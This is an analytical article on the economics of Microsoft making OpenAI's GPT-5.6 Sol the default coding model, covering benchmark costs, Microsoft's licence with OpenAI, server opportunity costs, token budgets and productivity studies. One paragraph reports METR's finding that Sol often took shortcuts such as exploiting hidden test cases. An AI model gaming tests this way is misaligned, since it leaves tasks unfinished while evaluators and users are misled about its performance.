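On code upgrades, Sonnet 4.6 cost less than half as much per success as Sonnet 5. Its token prices were higher and it failed more often, but Sonnet 5 used about ten times as many tokens. On architecture tasks, the two succeeded equally often and Sonnet 5 was cheaper. This is a bit odd, since Sonnet 5's median token count was 12 times as high there. Its one-third lower token prices can't offset that unless nearly all the extra tokens were cheap cached ones.

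Microsoft also counted an attempt at the right task as a success, whether or not the result was correct. Neither Sonnet 4.6 nor Sonnet 5 produced a correct configuration in any of the code upgrades. On architecture, Sonnet 4.6's output scored 90 percent for following established conventions and Sonnet 5's scored 78 percent. Multiplying the success rates by these scores brings the cost per success to about 80 cents for both models.

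Five of Sonnet 4.6's six failures on code upgrades came from a single scenario, in which it chose the wrong version number every time, so retrying would only have added to the bill. It passed nine out of ten runs on the other two upgrades, so a sensible team would use Sonnet 4.6 for those and pay for Sonnet 5 on the one it kept failing.

### Sol compared with Claude

The main independent measurements of Sol come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and had early access to GPT-5.6. Its Intelligence Index covers reasoning, science, coding and office work, and its Coding Agent Index combines three tests of agents on software tasks. The table shows the July results at each model's maximum effort setting.

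| Model | Intelligence Index | Cost per Intelligence task | Coding Agent Index | Coding cost per attempt (Sol = 100) | Coding cost per finished task (Sol = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | $1.04 | 80.0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 55 | $0.55 | 77.4 | 40 | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | $0.21 | 74.6 | 20 | 21 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $2.75 | 77.2 | 167 | 173 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | – | 72.5 | 111 | 123 |

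Most of these figures appear in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026). OpenAI's launch post gives the coding scores to one decimal place, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks* gives Fable 5's cost. The last column treats each coding score as a success rate. This is only roughly right because each score is an average of three tests.

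For an engineer who had been using Fable 5 or Opus 4.8, Sol was plausibly cheaper per finished task, by about 42 percent compared with Fable 5 and 18 percent compared with Opus 4.8. An engineer switching from GPT-5.5 would save less. Artificial Analysis found that Sol used 15,000 output tokens per Intelligence Index task and GPT-5.5 used 16,000, at the same price per token. Sol also scored higher on coding (80, against 76.4), so needing fewer retries would save a little more.

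OpenAI changed its figures for the coding index during July. In its launch post, it put Sol's cost about a third below Fable 5's, but by July 29 it was advertising a saving of more than half. Artificial Analysis measured a saving of about 40 percent. On the Intelligence Index, OpenAI put Sol's cost at roughly half of Fable 5's, while Artificial Analysis found it was only 38 percent of Fable 5's. In a footnote to the launch post, OpenAI says it estimates costs by simulating them offline and warns that real results may vary substantially.

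OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said on CNBC that Sol was 54 percent more token-efficient at agentic coding. Addy Osmani, a software engineer, complained that the number had no stated baseline. The baseline was almost certainly Fable 5, because Friar reports that Sol used 54 percent fewer output tokens than "another leading model" on the coding index, and the launch post says Sol used less than half as many as Fable 5.

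Sol compares less favorably on other tests. In OpenAI's launch table, it scores 64.6 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems, compared with 80 percent for Fable 5 and 69.2 percent for Opus 4.8. If the ratios between the models' costs per attempt were the same as on the coding index, Sol would still be about a quarter cheaper than Fable 5 per finished task, but only 4 percent cheaper than Opus 4.8.

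In early September, Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind the web-programming framework, published results from 63 coding runs per model. Sol passed 84 percent, Fable 5 passed 90 percent, and Opus 5, which Anthropic had released shortly before Parikh's memo, passed 92 percent. The results for the Claude models again show that a lower token price doesn't always mean a lower total cost. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 both passed 58 runs. Fable 5.1 costs twice as much per token for new input and output, but its total bill was $75, compared with $120 for Opus 5.

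Sol may also look more successful in tests than it is. The Batch's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, couldn't give Sol a clean score because it so often took shortcuts, such as exploiting hidden test cases. METR estimated that Sol could work by itself on tasks of 11.3 hours if shortcuts counted as failures, and of more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. If an engineer's agent passes the tests without fixing the fault, the session still costs money but the task isn't finished.

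All of these comparisons also apply less directly to Microsoft because its engineers use GitHub Copilot, whereas Artificial Analysis ran Sol in OpenAI's Codex and the Claude models in Anthropic's Claude Code. Copilot manages prompts and tools differently from both.

### Where the savings come from

OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.6 both to succeed at tasks and to take a more direct route through them. Lovable, which makes app-building software, told OpenAI that GPT-5.6 needed roughly 25 percent fewer steps than its previous model. Shortening the 40-call session by 25 percent, to 30 calls, would reduce its cost with Sol from $3.32 to $2.29. The saving is larger, at 31 percent, because the ten calls removed have the longest prompts.

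GPT-5.6 can also write small programs that call tools and filter the results. If an agent is looking for one error in ten log files, it can have a program search them and return only the relevant lines, instead of adding all ten files to its history.

OpenAI made similar changes in Codex. It loads the descriptions of many tools only when it needs them, and by default it keeps no more than 10,000 tokens of output from a tool. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that shorter standing instructions cut total tokens by 41 to 66 percent in a sample of internal coding runs, while scores rose by 10 to 15 percent. Microsoft's engineers benefit from this only to the extent that GitHub has shortened Copilot's prompts too.

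Other improvements made the model cheaper for OpenAI to run. Sol rewrote some of the low-level code that runs its calculations on the chips, which helped cut serving costs by 20 percent. OpenAI also improved its speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. When the large model accepts the draft, it avoids making a separate pass for each token. Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the small model, and token generation became more than 15 percent more efficient.

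Customers who pay list prices save nothing from cheaper serving until OpenAI lowers those prices, and it hadn't lowered Sol's when Parikh sent the memo. Microsoft's costs differ from list prices, as the next section explains.

### Why not Terra or Luna?

A week before the memo, Suleyman argued that companies should choose a point on the curve of performance against cost. The curve, which Artificial Analysis calls the Pareto frontier, consists of the combinations of model and setting that no other option beats on quality without costing more per task, or on cost without lower quality. Choosing an option off the curve means paying more or getting worse work than necessary. Along the curve, better work costs more, so a company has to decide how much quality each kind of work needs.

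Suleyman thought that Microsoft could get better performance for its money by training models for particular products. His best example was the security system MDASH, which beat Anthropic's Mythos by 12 points on the CyberGym benchmark at half the cost. He also wanted every model to be replaceable, in case one became unavailable because of a security incident, a business dispute or politics. That worry was reasonable, since the US government had forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for a while in June.

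By Suleyman's standard, Terra is easy to rule out. Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) found, before the July 30 price cuts, that for each of Terra's effort settings, a setting of Sol or Luna was either better at no extra cost or as good for less. The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does, and it can affect cost as much as the choice of model. In Artificial Analysis' later comparison, *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*, Sol cost 18 cents per task at low effort, which presumably reflects a price cut in August. At July's prices, that would be about 23 to 27 cents, roughly a quarter of the cost at maximum effort. The published quotations from Parikh's memo don't mention an effort setting.

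Microsoft gave customers different advice. When the three models became available in Copilot, GitHub called Terra "the balanced default" for everyday coding and recommended Sol for complex reasoning and long-running work.

Luna is harder to rule out, because it was so cheap by the time of the memo. The 40-call session cost about $3.19 less with Luna than with Sol. Luna scored 5.4 points lower on the coding index, which would mean about five more failures in every hundred sessions. At that rate, Luna saves money unless each failure costs more than $59, or 35 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. In the Ruby on Rails test the gap was 11 points, which lowers the break-even point to 17 minutes. An engineer can easily spend that long finding and undoing an agent's wrong fix, so Sol could well be the cheaper model for difficult work, though it costs more on routine jobs, where both models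 nearly always succeed.

Augment Code, which sells coding agents, chose Sol as Microsoft did and made it the default in its product Cosmos on July 29. Zhan (2026) explains in *The best value for every token* that Augment rules out every model below a minimum pass rate and then picks the one with the lowest cost per task. The result depends on that minimum. If it were 78 on the coding index, Sol would be the only one of the five models in the table above to qualify. At 74, Luna would also qualify, and Augment would pick it because it costs much less per task. Zhan doesn't say what Augment's minimum is, and Microsoft hasn't published any test behind its own decision.

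Microsoft may have chosen Sol before July 30, when Luna still cost five times as much as it did the following week. It may also have wanted a single default that could handle its engineers' hardest problems, and accepted overpaying on the easy ones.

OpenAI suggests avoiding some of that waste by having Sol plan a change and Luna write and test it. If Sol makes ten calls to produce a plan, and Luna then starts a new 30-call session with the 3,000-token plan added to the usual context, the job would cost about 77 cents instead of $3.32. This assumes that Luna can carry out the plan. A fixed default doesn't encourage this approach, because the engineer has to remember to change models halfway through.

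### Sol among the models of November 2026

On August 21, about two and a half weeks after the memo, OpenAI cut Sol's price to $4 per million tokens of new input and $20 per million tokens of output. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) calls this a promotional price, available until at least November 21. The cut came as OpenAI faced growing competition from Anthropic and Chinese models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Cuts Developer Pricing For Frontier GPT-5.6 Sol Model* (2026).

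In September, Sol scored 55 on a harder version of the Coding Agent Index, behind three newer models: Opus 5 at 60, and Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra, both at 62. Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as Sol's, but Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) found that it used a third as many per task. Astra cost $7.09 per task, about 15 percent more than Sol. Dividing each model's cost per task by its score gives about $11.40 per finished task for Astra and $11.20 for Sol, so the stronger model cost almost the same. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* now lists the September model as deprecated.

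The late November edition of GitHub's *How model pricing works* still lists GPT-5.6 Sol at the reduced price. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol with some newer models in Copilot, again assuming equal token use.

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | 40-call session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4.00 | $0.40 | $20 | $2.53 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10 | $0.96 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50 | $6.32 |
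| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20 | $1.93 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40 | $3.25 |

Much of the difference comes from cached input, which makes up most of an agent's tokens. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol for new input and output but half as much for cached input. The session would therefore cost slightly less with Fable 5.2 than it did with GPT-5.6 Sol when Parikh made GPT-5.6 Sol the default. GPT-6.1 Sol is the more direct replacement and costs 38 percent as much as GPT-5.6 Sol does now for the same tokens.

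## What running OpenAI's models costs Microsoft itself

Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's technology and data centres that can run it, so an engineer's session with Sol may cost the company much less than the $3.32 an outside customer would have paid at July list prices. CNBC attributes the new default to Microsoft's intellectual property rights, an explanation that depends on this cost advantage. The advantage is large when Microsoft's servers are idle but can disappear when they are full.

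### The agreement with OpenAI

Microsoft holds about 27 percent of OpenAI and has committed $13 billion in funding to it, according to Game Industry Library's *Microsoft 10-Q Q3 FY2026* (2026). The two companies signed a new agreement in October 2025. The Next Web reports that it lets Microsoft build its own frontier models, which the earlier contract had prohibited.

The companies amended the agreement on April 27, 2026, and the amended terms were in force when Parikh wrote his memo. Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) published the same summary of them:

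- Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property for models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
- Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue.
- OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030, at the same percentage as before but only up to a total cap.
- OpenAI's products normally appear first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, but OpenAI can sell them through any other cloud too.

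Neither company gave the percentage or the cap. A source told CNBC that OpenAI pays 20 percent, according to Quartz (2026).

The licence could make Sol cheap because it lets Microsoft run OpenAI's models itself instead of buying every token from OpenAI. The published summary doesn't mention a per-token fee for running the models this way, but a fee may still exist, since the companies reduced a long contract to a few bullet points. The Next Web describes Microsoft's access as "discounted", which suggests that Microsoft pays something in at least some cases.

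### The $24.1 billion from OpenAI

Microsoft reported $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in fiscal 2026, which ended on June 30. The figure includes Azure services and OpenAI's revenue-share payments, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft po raz pierwszy wyjawił, ile zarobił na współpracy z OpenAI*. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6 billion at the end of that fiscal year and has committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

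OpenAI pays Microsoft the $24.1 billion, so the figure doesn't measure what Microsoft spends on using OpenAI's models. When a Microsoft engineer runs Sol on Microsoft's own servers, the session adds to the company's costs but not to this revenue. Microsoft also hasn't published what it costs to serve OpenAI, as Prior (2026) points out in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*, so nobody can use the figure to work out the cost of a token.

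金融界's *微软披露，OpenAI贡献微软七成AI收入，达241亿美元* (2026), an AI-generated article, estimates that OpenAI provided about 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue. The estimate is rough because Microsoft didn't publish its total AI revenue for the year. Even if it is right, it measures how much Microsoft depends on OpenAI as a customer, not what Microsoft spends to run OpenAI's models.

Microsoft probably counts the cost of its engineers' tokens as research and development. Its *Form 10-K* (2026) reports $35.6 billion of expenses in that category. The total also includes salaries and the cost of training AI models, and Microsoft doesn't list engineers' AI use separately.

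### Whose machines run Sol

In late July, GitHub listed both OpenAI and "GitHub's Azure infrastructure" as hosts for GPT-5.6 Sol in Copilot, but didn't say how it divided requests between them. OpenAI has agreed with GitHub not to retain Copilot users' data. GitHub would hardly need that agreement if every request stayed on Azure, so some requests probably go to OpenAI's servers.

Azure was able to run Sol that summer. *Add a Microsoft Foundry model to the GitHub Copilot app* (El Bruno, August 18, 2026) showed how to connect Copilot to a copy of Sol on Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications. But customers set up and pay for that copy separately, so it doesn't show where Copilot's ordinary requests go.

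Microsoft 365 Copilot also uses both routes. In a notice to administrators, Microsoft (2026) described the models hosted by OpenAI as a way to get new capabilities quickly. If GitHub follows the same pattern, it may have relied more on OpenAI's servers just after Sol's launch in July and moved more work to Azure later.

The route matters because Microsoft presumably has to pay OpenAI for requests that OpenAI handles. Suppose a job costs $10 at list price and Microsoft gets no discount. If OpenAI owes Microsoft its usual 20 percent on this sale, Microsoft gets $2 back and its net cost is $8. The companies haven't said whether sales to Microsoft count toward those payments. If OpenAI is going to reach the payment cap before 2030 anyway, Microsoft gets the $2 sooner but receives no more in total.

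### What Microsoft pays Anthropic

GitHub lists Amazon, Google and Anthropic, but not Microsoft, as hosts of the Claude models in Copilot. Another company therefore presumably bills Microsoft for Claude sessions there.

Mustafa Suleyman told Bloomberg in June that "we pay a lot of money to Anthropic" but gave no figure. The best available figure is October's reduced projection of about $670 million for internal use in 2026. No published report gives the underlying price per token.

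In the same interview, Suleyman said that "many, many people in our organisation are spending millions of dollars" on tokens. This is hard to reconcile with the guidelines, in which many engineers spend at most a few thousand dollars a month. Even $1 million a year is more than $83,000 a month. He probably meant people in charge of products or large teams.

Microsoft has also invested in Anthropic. It recorded a $3.2 billion gain on the investment in the April–June quarter (Microsoft, 2026), nearly five times the reduced estimate of its yearly bill. Microsoft would have had almost all of that gain even if its engineers had never used Claude, so the gain doesn't make Claude cheap for the company.

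Suleyman singled out Anthropic as expensive, but Microsoft had similar worries about OpenAI. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites a Bloomberg source who said in July that Microsoft was increasingly concerned about the cost of both suppliers' top models. On a call with investors later that month, Microsoft (2026) said that its own model handled the most common tasks in Excel at "significantly lower cost" than GPT-5.6. This suggests that using GPT-5.6 costs Microsoft a meaningful amount.

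### Three costs of the same job

Take a coding job that would cost an outside customer $10 with Sol. This is its list price, P.

If Microsoft runs the job on its own servers, it also has a marginal cost, M, the extra cost of serving that job. Once Microsoft has bought the servers, M is mostly electricity. Microsoft doesn't publish M, so we assume it is $2.

The third cost is the opportunity cost, which arises because the job takes up server time that Microsoft could have sold. If a customer would have used that time for an identical job, Microsoft loses the customer's $10 but avoids spending $2 to serve the customer. It gives up a profit of P − M, or $8. Some internal jobs displace a customer and others don't, so let f be the fraction that do:

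Average cost to Microsoft = M + f(P − M)

| State of the data centres | List price | Marginal cost | Opportunity cost | Cost to Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity (f = 0) | $10 | $2 | $0 | $2 |
| Half of internal jobs displace a customer (f = 0.5) | $10 | $2 | $4 | $6 |
| Full (f = 1) | $10 | $2 | $8 | $10 |

When Microsoft has spare capacity, running Sol costs it a fifth of the list price. When its data centres are full, each internal job displaces a customer's job that would cost the same to run, so it costs Microsoft the full $10 in lost revenue.

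Assuming none of Claude's hosts rent servers from Azure, Claude doesn't use Microsoft's servers, so it costs Microsoft its price, C, however busy Azure is. Suppose one Claude model would do the job for $12 and a cheaper one for $8. When Azure has spare capacity, Sol saves Microsoft $10 compared with the first and $6 compared with the second. When Azure's data centres are full, Sol saves only $2 compared with the first and costs $2 more than the second, so Microsoft would do better to have the engineer use the cheaper Claude model and sell the server time.

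Another model costs Microsoft the same as Sol when f, the share of internal jobs that displace a customer, equals (C − M) ÷ (P − M). For the $8 model, that share is 75 percent. Above it, the $8 model is cheaper than Sol.

The main weakness in the argument that Microsoft's rights make OpenAI's models cheap is that the licence gives it no advantage when Azure is full. Microsoft then has to compare Sol and Claude at list prices, as any other company would. Sol may still be the better choice, since it cost about 42 percent less than Fable 5 per finished task at list prices in the July coding tests. But that saving is available to every company, so Microsoft's special rights aren't needed to explain its decision.

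The result depends on what Microsoft could have earned from the server time. Large customers often negotiate discounts, and if the displaced customer would have paid only $7, the internal job costs Microsoft $7 and Sol is again cheaper than the $8 Claude model. If a different product could have earned $15 from the same server time at the same running cost, the job costs $15 and even the $12 model is cheaper than Sol. Microsoft also loses less if the customer waits for a free server instead of going elsewhere.

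The April amendment probably raised the opportunity cost in two ways. First, Microsoft no longer has to share its revenue with OpenAI. If it still owed OpenAI 20 percent of the customer's $10, the internal job would cost it $8 in lost revenue instead of $10. (The 20 percent is an assumption, since the reported rate is for OpenAI's payments to Microsoft.) Second, customers who can't get Sol on Azure can now buy it from Amazon, so they have less reason to wait.

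### The cost of adding servers

The $2 covers one extra job on servers that Microsoft already owns. If thousands of engineers run agents every day, Microsoft has to buy more servers, which it expects to last two to six years. Its depreciation expense, which spreads the cost of buildings and equipment over their useful lives, rose from $22 billion in fiscal 2025 to $34.3 billion in fiscal 2026.

Microsoft's cloud business had a gross margin of 66 percent that year, so every $10 of sales cost about $3.40 to provide, including depreciation. For the long-run cost of the Sol job, $3.40 is a better starting point than $2, but it may be too low. Microsoft attributes the recent fall in its cloud margin to AI infrastructure and growing use of AI products, so Sol's own margin could easily be worse than the average.

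Better software and chips reduce these costs. Nadella told investors that Microsoft had quadrupled the throughput of its Copilot workloads since the start of the year. He also said that Microsoft's own Maia 200 chip was now running OpenAI's models and delivered 30 percent better performance per dollar than the newest other hardware the company uses. If throughput on Sol quadrupled too, the marginal cost in the example would fall from $2 to 50 cents. Microsoft would save the full $1.50 if it had spare capacity.

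If data centres were full, higher throughput would save Microsoft nothing on an internal job that displaced a customer's. The internal job would cost $0.50 to run instead of $2, but the customer's job would also have become cheaper to serve, so Microsoft would lose $9.50 of profit instead of $8 and the total cost would still be $10. Higher throughput would still help by letting Microsoft run more jobs before it has to turn a customer away.

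### How full the data centres were

Azure was short of capacity in the summer of 2026. The day after Microsoft's July earnings call, Foley (2026) wrote in *Microsoft: Expect Capacity Constraints, CapEx Acceleration to Continue* that customers should expect the constraints to last for the foreseeable future. The memo followed less than a week later.

Demand was growing quickly. Azure's revenue from April to June was 43 percent higher than a year earlier. Microsoft opened 31 data centres and added another gigawatt of capacity in those three months, and it expected to roughly double its total capacity in two years. It had also signed leases worth $329.1 billion, mainly for data centres, that hadn't yet begun. Microsoft probably had few idle servers, since it was committing so much money to new ones.

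Even during a shortage, some servers can be idle at times. Microsoft may have spare chips in one region while customers wait in another, or spare chips at night. Some spare servers may also be unsuitable for a model as large as Sol. f therefore varies by place and hour, and outsiders can't calculate it. It was probably well above zero during American working hours, when many of Microsoft's engineers and customers were using AI at the same time.

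Microsoft could lower its costs by running some agents at night. An engineer who needs an answer in two minutes can't wait, but an agent checking a large codebase for old bugs could start at midnight. In the example, moving the job from a full hour to an empty one would save $8, more than most model changes would. This idea doesn't appear in the published parts of the memo or guidelines.

### What the dashboard dollars measure

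Microsoft hasn't said how it calculates the spending figures it shows employees. They are most likely based on list prices, because GitHub bills GPT-5.6 at "provider list pricing" and an internal dashboard that used GitHub's billing data would show the same amounts unless Microsoft applied a discount.

If so, an engineer's $1,000 of Sol use could cost Microsoft between $200 and $1,000, using the ratio from the example. The same amount of Claude use would cost it $1,000, less any discount Microsoft has negotiated with Claude's suppliers. The dashboard would show $1,000 for each, though only the Claude use would necessarily require Microsoft to pay another company. Reports that engineers spend thousands of dollars a month may therefore overstate what Microsoft pays for their AI use, particularly if they mostly use Sol.

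List price is a sensible figure to show engineers when the data centres are full. Suppose an experiment is worth $5 to Microsoft and has a list price of $10. If it would displace a customer, Microsoft would lose $5 overall, and an engineer would be right to drop it. If the servers are idle, the experiment costs only $2 and Microsoft would gain $3, but an engineer who sees $10 on the dashboard will probably drop it anyway.

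Showing engineers the marginal cost would cause the opposite problem. At $2, they would run the experiment even at the busiest time of day, when it costs Microsoft $10. A price that changed with the time of day would be more accurate, but tiresome for someone trying to fix a bug.

The division targets may have a similar flaw. If Microsoft counts spending at list prices, a division that moves $1,000 of work from Claude to Sol at the same list price gets no closer to its target, even though the company may have saved several hundred dollars. Its managers would have little reason to encourage the switch. Making Sol the default avoids this problem, since most engineers will use it regardless of the price on the dashboard.

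### "The ultimate admission"

Microsoft could clearly afford what its staff were using, though the employee who gave the memo to 404 Media called the budgets "the ultimate admission" that the company couldn't afford unlimited use of its own AI products. Its operating profit was $155.2 billion in fiscal 2026. In the two quarters before the memo, its net income was $31.8 billion from January to March, as Microsoft (2026) reported in April, and $35.8 billion from April to June.

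Even if all 223,000 employees, including lawyers and salespeople, used an implausibly high $3,000 worth of tokens every month at list prices, the annual total would be about $8 billion, or 5 percent of Microsoft's operating profit. The company returned more than that to shareholders between April and June alone.

The complaint is more reasonable if "without limits" is meant literally. If 100,000 Microsoft employees matched the $600 a day that OpenAI's researchers reportedly use, they would use $15 billion worth of tokens over 250 working days. At $7,000 a day, which some of those researchers exceed, the total would be $175 billion, more than Microsoft's operating profit. People can run agents day and night, so their use has no natural limit. But almost no company could afford this, so Microsoft would not be admitting much by saying that it can't.

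The employee's argument is somewhat stronger when based on capital spending. Microsoft's capital spending from April to June was $41 billion, about two-thirds of it on short-lived assets such as chips. That was 70 percent more than a year earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*. Microsoft's free cash flow, the cash left after paying for these investments, fell 23 percent to $19.6 billion. Over the full fiscal year, capital spending exceeded $145 billion. Executives under this pressure may well look for savings everywhere.

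Savings on engineers' tokens would cover very little of the cost of Microsoft's data centres. The reported cut in projected spending on Anthropic was about $330 million, or 0.2 percent of a year's capital spending. The cut is still worth making if engineers were getting little benefit from the tokens.

TNW drew a more modest conclusion than the employee did: uncapped token spending can grow faster than the productivity it brings. This fits the evidence better, because a company can cut waste even when it can easily afford it. Microsoft also has reason to set budgets because its server capacity is scarce. Parikh's memo compared tokens to "every other critical resource", and Azure server time was both critical and in short supply that week. If an engineer's unwanted prototype takes up servers that a customer is waiting for, Microsoft loses a sale.

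Ordinary businesses, which pay list prices, have more reason to worry about cost than Microsoft does. A company that buys Sol through Copilot pays $10 for the job at three in the morning, when running it might cost Microsoft only $2.

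## Whether more AI spending produces more useful work

The best public evidence of what individual Microsoft employees spend on AI is a spreadsheet where they voluntarily compare their pay. *Microsoft Tokenmaxxing King Spent $28,000 on AI in a Single Month* (Landymore, 2026) says the spreadsheet gained a column titled "AI $ Usage Per Month" in 2026. Business Insider reported in August that nearly 600 US employees had contributed to the spreadsheet and about 350 of them had filled in the AI column. The median spending among those 350 was about $300 over 28 days.

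TechRadar gives the median for seven divisions and the highest entry for four of them.

| Division | Median over 28 days | Highest entry reported |
|---|---|---|
| CoreAI | $975 | $16,000 |
| Security | $526 | $10,000 |
| Microsoft AI | $490 | – |
| Cloud and AI | $325 | $15,000 |
| Experiences and Devices | $250 | – |
| Azure | $241 | – |
| Customer and Partner Solutions | $134 | $28,000 |

Parikh's group had the highest median, which is unsurprising because it builds Microsoft's coding tools. The $28,000 entry is exactly $1,000 a day, so it may be a guess or a typo. It could also be real, since some OpenAI researchers reportedly use seven times as much in a day. The four highest entries raise the average of all 350 entries by almost $200, so the average is probably far above the median.

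Business Insider found no meaningful link between an employee's AI use and their bonus, raise or chance of promotion, according to TNW. This doesn't show that the spending was useless. The 350 people who filled in the spreadsheet are less than 0.2 percent of Microsoft's staff, they chose to take part, and nobody checked their figures. If people mostly took part when they had either a large bonus or a large AI bill to show off, those with small bills would tend to have large bonuses, which could hide a real link between heavy use and good reviews. A sample of 350 is also too small to distinguish a correlation of less than about 0.1 from chance.

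Pay is a poor measure of output. A bonus usually rewards a year's work, but the AI column covers four weeks. Managers also have limited bonus money, so if AI made a whole team 20 percent faster, its members wouldn't all get bigger bonuses. The finding is more informative about incentives. If it holds across Microsoft, the engineers who inflated their usage for fear of a bad review gained little from it.

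### Randomised trials

Engineers who choose to make heavy use of AI differ from those who don't, so in the most reliable studies, researchers assign access at random. In the largest such study, Zheyuan Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. Developers with access to an AI assistant completed 26 percent more tasks, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that most of the gain came from junior staff. Senior developers who knew their code well sped up little or not at all.

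The experiments tested Microsoft's own GitHub Copilot, so the company had an interest in the result. Copilot was then an inexpensive autocomplete tool, so the experiments are weak evidence about agents that cost hundreds of dollars a month.

In the first half of 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested early agents with 16 experienced developers, who did 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. Fortune reports that the developers had expected AI to speed them up, and afterwards they still believed that it had.

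METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones 4 percent less. The range of uncertainty for each estimate includes a slowdown of up to 9 percent.

METR thinks the true gain was larger, because 30 to 50 percent of the developers said they had held back tasks from the trial that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI saves one hour on eight of them and eight hours on each of the other two. The true saving is 24 percent, but if the developer holds back those two, the trial would measure only 10 percent.

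A reanalysis of the second trial, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), weakly supports METR's suspicion. It estimated a 6 percent speedup overall and 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot. But no reanalysis can include tasks that developers never submitted. Both of METR's trials also predate GPT-5.6 Sol by months, so they probably understate what agents could do by the time of Parikh's memo.

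### Microsoft's own study

The best evidence about agents at Microsoft is in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), by three of the company's employees, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva. It measures output in merged pull requests, which are proposed sets of code changes that developers have accepted and added to the main project.

The study followed engineers who used Claude Code or Copilot's command-line tool between January 5 and 11, 2026. The researchers used the records of engineers who had never used either tool to estimate how many pull requests the first group would have merged without the agents. The first group merged 24 percent more than that estimate over the next four months, with a 95 percent interval of 14.5 to 33.7 percent. Everyone already had Copilot in their code editors, so this is the gain from adding command-line agents to earlier AI tools.

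The gain in merged pull requests was 29 percent in February and 20 percent in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with a false start date of October 2025 and found no effect, which is reassuring. But the engineers chose to adopt the tools. Some may have tried an agent because they were about to start a busy coding project, and they would have merged more pull requests that spring anyway.

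The researchers also compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 15 percent more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50 percent more when they used one on at least five days. Murphy-Hill and colleagues don't treat this as proof that the extra use caused the extra output. The comparison adjusts for company-wide holidays but not for one person's leave or a week full of meetings. An engineer who is on leave all week, for example, uses no agents and merges very little.

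The study counted days of use rather than spending. An engineer who asks an agent one question a day counts the same as one who runs ten agents all week, so the study can't show whether the second engineer's larger bill is worthwhile.

Copilot's tool was associated with a 25 percent gain and Claude Code with an 11 percent gain. This result suits Microsoft, which owns GitHub and had told most engineers to stop using Claude Code by the time the paper came out. Murphy-Hill and colleagues disclose their employer's interest and suggest that engineers may have used the two tools for different kinds of work.

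Anthropic has reported a larger increase. Pull requests per engineer per day rose 67 percent as its engineering staff and their use of Claude grew, and 132 engineers it surveyed reported a productivity gain of 50 percent, according to O'Reilly. Anthropic sells Claude, and a before-and-after figure from a fast-growing company can't separate the effect of AI from other changes.

### More code and more useful software

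Developers can merge more code without producing more useful software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured both for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. The researchers compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Wharton's Mack Institute and the Chicago AI Incubator helped pay for the research, which also used Microsoft's internal usage data.

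The table shows the estimated effect of adopting autocomplete, then agents that work alongside a developer, and finally agents that work on their own.

| Measure | Level after adopting all three (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers wrote about 17 times as much code but released only 30 percent more software. The paper attributes the difference to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. It estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so extra code is a poor substitute for extra human work.

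In a simplified version of the model, with code C and human effort H given equal weight and both starting at 1:

Output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If people do the same amount of work as before, output rises by 21 percent when AI doubles the amount of code and by 26 percent when AI increases it tenfold. Code beyond that adds almost nothing. A company in this position would do better to spend its next dollar on reviewing code than on writing it. Agents can also review code, so output can rise further if people come to trust those reviews.

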